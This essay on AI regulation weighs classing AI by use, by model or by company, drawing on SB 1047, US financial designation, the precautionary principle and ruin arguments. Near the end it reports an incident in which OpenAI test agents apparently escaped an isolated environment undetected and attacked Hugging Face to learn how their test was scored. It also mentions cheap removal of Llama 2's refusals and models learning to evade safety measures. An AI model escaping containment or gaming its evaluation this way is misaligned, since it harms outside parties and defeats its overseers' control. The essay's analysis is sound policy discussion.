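Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued in 2024, when California was debating a bill called SB 1047, that the law should regulate the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. He pointed out that an electric motor can end up in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that manufacturers would stop making motors, or make them too weak to be useful, if the law held them liable for whatever their customers did.

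Ng's argument is strongest when the manufacturer loses control of its product at the point of sale. A motor company doesn't know what its motors are doing today. But a provider that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can refuse some of them. The comparison with motors fits better when a provider publishes a model for download, although the provider could still have decided not to publish it.

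SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it ignored whether a system would work in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Those objections support classing by use. But he also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, which is an objection to compute thresholds and could equally support stricter rules for models like ESM3. He did not consistently oppose regulating very large models, since a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that applies to their developers.

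### Classing by model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gives three reasons why rules on how AI is used may come too late. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release. Developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a released model, because users keep discovering ways around the safeguards. And abilities spread quickly once a model is published, stolen or copied by a competitor. The paper therefore proposes safety standards for the most capable models, registration so that officials know who is building them, and enforcement powers that might include licences.

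*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar position through liability law. It argues that the most capable models can be a threat "regardless of intended use". Software that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of what an employer does with it, but the model inside could learn to deceive people or get around safety measures during training, before anyone has thought of using it for hiring. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk begin with pre-training for much the same reason. The paper adds that a company may use its best models internally for a long time to speed up its own research, where outsiders cannot see them.

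Classifying individual models is difficult because the system that acts is sometimes larger than one model. Developers combine models, give them tools and run many copies at once, and the resulting system may do things that no single copy could. Providers also replace their models every few months, so officials may finish studying one after its successor is already on sale.

### Classing by company

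Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should place duties on large developers rather than on particular models. In their view, much of the danger depends on how a company protects its models from theft, what it uses them for internally, and how it responds to a worrying test result. A company also lasts longer than its models. They suggest basing these duties on something like a developer's yearly spending on AI research and development.

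The history of other dangerous industries supports them. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while the formal procedures looked satisfactory. Another example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Price (2023), recounts that NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. An inspector who examined only the shuttle might have missed this disagreement within the organisation.

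Nuclear law also treats companies differently from the motor manufacturers in Ng's analogy. According to Kierans and colleagues, a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate, and they think AI companies should be responsible for misuse in the same way. Liability can make a company careful about harm it could pay for. It is a weaker deterrent to harm that the whole industry could not pay for, and no deterrent to ruin, because no court would remain to enforce it.

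California's SB 53 classifies by both model and company. Its strictest duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois' law has a revenue threshold too. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares small firms. But it would miss a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell, which a threshold based on research spending would cover. Neither threshold would cover a few people who download a published model and remove its safeguards.

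### Firms and activities in American finance

American financial regulators have gone back and forth on a similar choice since the 2008 crash. The insurance group AIG nearly collapsed that year, largely because a unit with a few hundred employees had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. The state officials who supervised AIG's insurance companies had no authority over that unit.

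In 2010 the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators. It can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the whole financial system. The council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost the company. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three.

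In 2019 the council decided to address risky activities across the market first, by asking existing regulators to deal with them. It would designate a company only if that failed. In 2023 it dropped this order, which made designation easier again. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the council, said it would pay more attention to economic growth and the burden of regulation. That suggests a move back towards the 2019 approach.

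Regulating an activity treats all firms alike, but regulators examine practices one at a time and may overlook a firm in which several of them interact. Designating a firm brings all its business under one supervisor, but officials must predict which firms would endanger the system if they failed, and a firm can challenge its designation in court. The European Commission would face the same problems of prediction and legal challenge if it used its power to designate an AI model below the compute threshold.

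Designation can also change how a company behaves. GE Capital sold most of its lending businesses, and the council then lifted its designation. An AI provider cannot leave the Act's stricter class in the same way, because it cannot reduce the compute it has already used to train a model.

American regulators could safely change their minds because the financial system could recover from the losses they were dealing with. If choosing the wrong unit to classify led regulators to miss a ruinous harm, nobody would be able to revise the guidance afterwards.

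### Calls to ban superintelligence

Hardly anyone wants to treat all AI as potentially ruinous. The strictest proposals single out superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023) takes the precautionary principle to mean that companies should have to show their AI products are safe before releasing them, and describes self-improving AI as the most dangerous kind.

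Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of its two authors, has since gone further, telling the podcast host Hagens (2026) that a pause would not be enough and that nobody should ever build general superintelligence. He said its developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however advanced the AI became and whoever attacked it. This is a version of the argument from repeated exposure, which fails if engineers can make the yearly risk fall fast enough. Yampolskiy replies that complex software never becomes that reliable, least of all software more intelligent than its makers. The first half of his reply fairly summarizes experience with software, but not every mistake in a complex program is a catastrophe.

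Other campaigners want a ban that could be lifted. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes a coalition of scientists, politicians and religious leaders who want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Like Taleb and colleagues, they put the burden of proof on the developer, although scientific consensus may be easier to reach than near-certainty. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes US Representative Yassamin Ansari, who also called for a ban in 2026, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of such systems.

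All these campaigners object to some kinds of AI system but not to others. Yampolskiy told Hagens that he likes technology and science and objects to one kind of system. Such systems are hard to identify in advance. If Anderljung and colleagues are right that abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer may build one without knowing. In practice a ban would have to rely on a measurable proxy for danger, such as training compute, and would sometimes stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

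### The precautionary principle applied to AI as a whole

Some writers apply an older, broader version of the precautionary principle to AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution opinion piece *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late* (2026) relies on a declaration from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin. The declaration calls for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. An ordinary hiring tool could meet that condition, because unfair rejection can damage a person's health. Taleb and colleagues wrote the ruin test to replace versions this broad.

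The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also says that the EU has officially applied the principle to AI through the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive. This is an overstatement, since Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned the proposed directive in early 2025.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching website at the University of Texas, answers "Probably not" to the question of whether the precautionary principle helps people judge AI development. Most versions of the principle require some scientific grounds for the feared harm, and experts disagree too strongly about AI to say whether the evidence is good enough. A ban would also sacrifice benefits, such as faster vaccine development. The first objection applies to the ruin test as well, because somebody still has to show how the harm could spread. The second is a strong objection to banning AI as a whole, but a much weaker one to banning a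 single dangerous use, because vaccine researchers could still use AI.

Price takes an intermediate position. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the human species. Anyone who dismisses the danger would therefore have to be extremely confident, and Price thinks many who do so have not earned that confidence.

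This is more useful than demanding proof of safety whenever harm is conceivable, but it leaves open what corresponds to a flight. If a flight corresponds to the release of a new model, a thousand releases at that rate would carry a total risk of about one in 10,000. If it corresponds to a single chatbot conversation, the same rate would allow a disaster within days. Price's rule is also a test for when to investigate a risk, which is a weaker step than banning its source.

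### What the ruin authors have said about AI

The philosopher Rupert Read has given the most alarming view of AI among the 2014 paper's authors. In *What is to be done?*, the summary of a talk, he very much doubts that people will build a genuine superintelligence, but he thinks "Stupid AI" could "quite easily destroy or at least massively diminish humanity". The ways he thinks this could happen include disinformation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse and dangerous synthetic biology, all of which AI might speed up. He considers it insane to leave AI largely unregulated.

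Read does not check AI against the three conditions of the ruin test in the summary, and massive diminishment is not necessarily ruin. His mechanism resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which separate kinds of damage make one another worse. If he is right, removing one harmful use would achieve little, because the danger would come from many uses together. But he does not estimate how much AI adds to any of these crises, several of which were serious before language models existed.

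Taleb's warning in February 2026 was about recoverable losses. He told a reporter that he expected bankruptcies among software companies and that markets were underestimating the chance of a large fall, according to Kniazhevich (2026), in *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*. He said investors always need hedges, which are investments that pay out when others lose. In *Cómo protegerse del riesgo de un apocalipsis provocado por la IA*, the economist Moyo explains that this advice doesn't carry over to an AI catastrophe, because bonds and options would be of little use if the catastrophe had also disabled the accounts and payment systems through which they pay.

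Neither Taleb nor two of his other co-authors, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, appear to have published a verdict on AI under the ruin test. The *Precautionary principle* page of NECSI, the institute Bar-Yam leads, lists their work on engineered crops and climate models. So it would be wrong to cite the group for or against a ban on AI.

Taleb, however, looks for a way to remove the ruinous part of banking and of nuclear power before condemning either as a whole, which bears directly on how to class a technology with many uses. In Ferriss's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, a 2023 podcast interview, he described banking as a very profitable business that occasionally loses everything on a small part of what it does. "If you just remove that, banks would do well," he said, and he thought the same was true of society. He also said that nuclear power is thin-tailed if a country builds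 many small reactors instead of one big one, because they would not all fail together. He admitted that one of his co-authors disagrees, and Scott Patterson, the journalist interviewed with him, identified that co-author as Read.

### When the worst use decides for the whole

The bank example suggests a general rule. A whole class should be judged by its worst use only if that use can cause ruin and nobody can separate it from the others. Ordinary law can deal with a use that is terrible but cannot cause ruin, as with the Grok images. If the worst use can cause ruin but is separable, a government can ban it and allow the others.

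An invented technology shows what separation has to achieve. Suppose it has 1,000 uses. One carries a risk of ruin of one in 1,000 a year, and the other 999 carry none. The chance of ruin over a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. Now suppose the government bans the dangerous use. Some people break the ban, so it removes only part of the risk:

| Share of the risk that the ban removes | Chance of ruin in a century |
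|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| 90% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |

A ban that cuts the chance of ruin from 10% to 1% is a great improvement, but 1% is still far too high for anyone who accepts the ruin test. The government could instead ban the whole technology. People would evade that ban too, smuggling and hiding the technology for its 999 good uses. If the ban removed 95% of the risk, the chance of ruin would be about 0.5%.

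It is unclear whether the extra half a percentage point is worth the loss of 999 uses. If ruin meant the death of eight billion people, half a percentage point would correspond to 40 million expected deaths. The lost uses might have saved more lives than that over a century, or far fewer. But if the government could enforce the narrow ban well enough to remove 99% of the risk, the narrow ban would be safer than the wide one and would preserve the other 999 uses. Such enforcement is plausible, since doctors, farmers and teachers would have no reason to break a ban that did not apply to them.

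Separation is therefore a matter of degree, and the comparison should be between two imperfect bans. Taleb suggested to Ferriss that insurability is a rough sign that a risk is thin-tailed and so manageable. An insurer could probably price claims against a hiring tool, but nobody could insure the world against extinction. A refusal to insure is a less reliable sign of a fat tail, because insurers also refuse risks when they merely lack data.

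### Electricity and steel

If a technology can be classed by its worst use, critics may ask why governments should tolerate electricity, which powers missile factories, or steel, which goes into tanks. The Noahpinion blog post *My thoughts on AI safety* suggests that social media might make societies collapse, that video games might distract people from having children, and that universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have doomed humanity to dwindle away. It argues that people who feared ruin that much would have remained hunter-gatherers.

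Most of these examples fail the first condition. A tank can destroy a town but not a civilisation. Birth rates fall slowly, and people can respond over several generations, so the decline is far from irreversible.

Nuclear war is the difficult case, because nobody could build or launch a missile without steel and electricity. But many countries have plenty of both and no nuclear weapons. They lack highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and fairly easy for inspectors to recognise. Governments can therefore control these materials without restricting steel. This approach is imperfect, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but rationing steel would not have improved it.

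The reply works only if the technology must also add substantially to the chance of ruin, not just appear somewhere in the chain of causes. A language model that corrects the spelling in a terrorist's letter contributes about as little as the steel in his desk. A model that supplied the one skill he lacked for making a pandemic virus would be closer to the enriched uranium.

A single model can have both helpful and dangerous abilities, and these share the same parameters, whereas uranium and steel are different materials in different buildings. Developers can sometimes weaken the dangerous abilities and keep the helpful ones, as EvolutionaryScale partly did by filtering the training data of the open version of ESM3. This may be impossible for finding software flaws, because security teams and criminals need the same ability. The provider then has to distinguish between users instead.

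### What makes separation fail for AI models

A provider normally separates permitted uses from dangerous ones by training the model to refuse some requests and by blocking others before they reach it. This works while the provider controls the model. Once people have their own copy, they can remove the refusals, as Gade and colleagues did with Llama 2 for less than $200. A legal ban on the dangerous use would still apply to these people, but the police would have to find them to enforce it.

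Copies also make the failure permanent. A government can close a factory that makes a banned chemical whenever inspectors find it, but it has only one opportunity to prevent the publication of a particular model. Suppose the ban in the invented example removes 90% of the risk, but each year there is a 5% chance that someone publishes a model that puts the dangerous use permanently beyond the ban's reach. The ban would last about 20 years on average, and the yearly risk would then return to one in 1,000. Over a century the chance of ruin would be about 8%, close to the 9.5% without any ban.

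The remaining cause of failure is action that nobody chose. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Hundreds of agents escaped the supposedly isolated test environment undetected and together attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

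Telling the Future describes the attack as an effort to get better test scores, while METR concluded that it was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. In both accounts, no person selected Hugging Face as a target. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its August report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

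The incident is good evidence that rules for uses can miss a danger, although it was nowhere near ruin and was partly chosen, since OpenAI had deliberately set the agents to work on hacking. It involved no customer and no product on sale, and no intended purpose included attacking another company. A ban on malicious hacking would not have distinguished this use from the others, because OpenAI's staff believed they were running a safety test.

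These failures call for different units of classification. The sensible choice is the smallest unit at which somebody can still stop the dangerous use:

- For a hiring tool, that is the use, because the vendor can correct the tool and the employer can switch it off.
- For a capable model on a provider's servers, it is the model, because the provider can refuse requests from any customer.
- For a model that its provider wants to publish, it is also the model, but officials have to reach their verdict before publication.
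- For agents that a developer runs internally, it is the company, because nobody else can see them or stop them.

A larger class is justified only if all the smaller units fail. Yampolskiy believes they will fail for superintelligence because no company could control it and no safeguard would last. If he is right, his permanent ban follows from this rule. The July incident supports him a little, because a leading company lost control of agents much weaker than a superintelligence. But OpenAI might have prevented the attack with better isolation and monitoring, and one failure does not prove that no future test can be secure.

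Under the smallest-unit rule, the same model can also be classed differently at different times. A model may be safe to class by its uses while it stays on the provider's servers, but need to be classed as a whole once the provider plans to publish it. The AI Act makes little allowance for this, because it classes models mostly by their training compute, which publication does not change.

Governments can also separate the technology from the things it could destroy. Moyo recommends stricter "air gaps", which disconnect critical networks from the public internet. This protects a waterworks from any model, whoever trained it and whatever its intended purpose. Taleb and colleagues accept this sort of barrier because it keeps a failure local. It would not protect against a designed virus or a campaign of manipulation. OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated, so inspectors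 would have to test such barriers themselves rather than rely on an operator's assurances.
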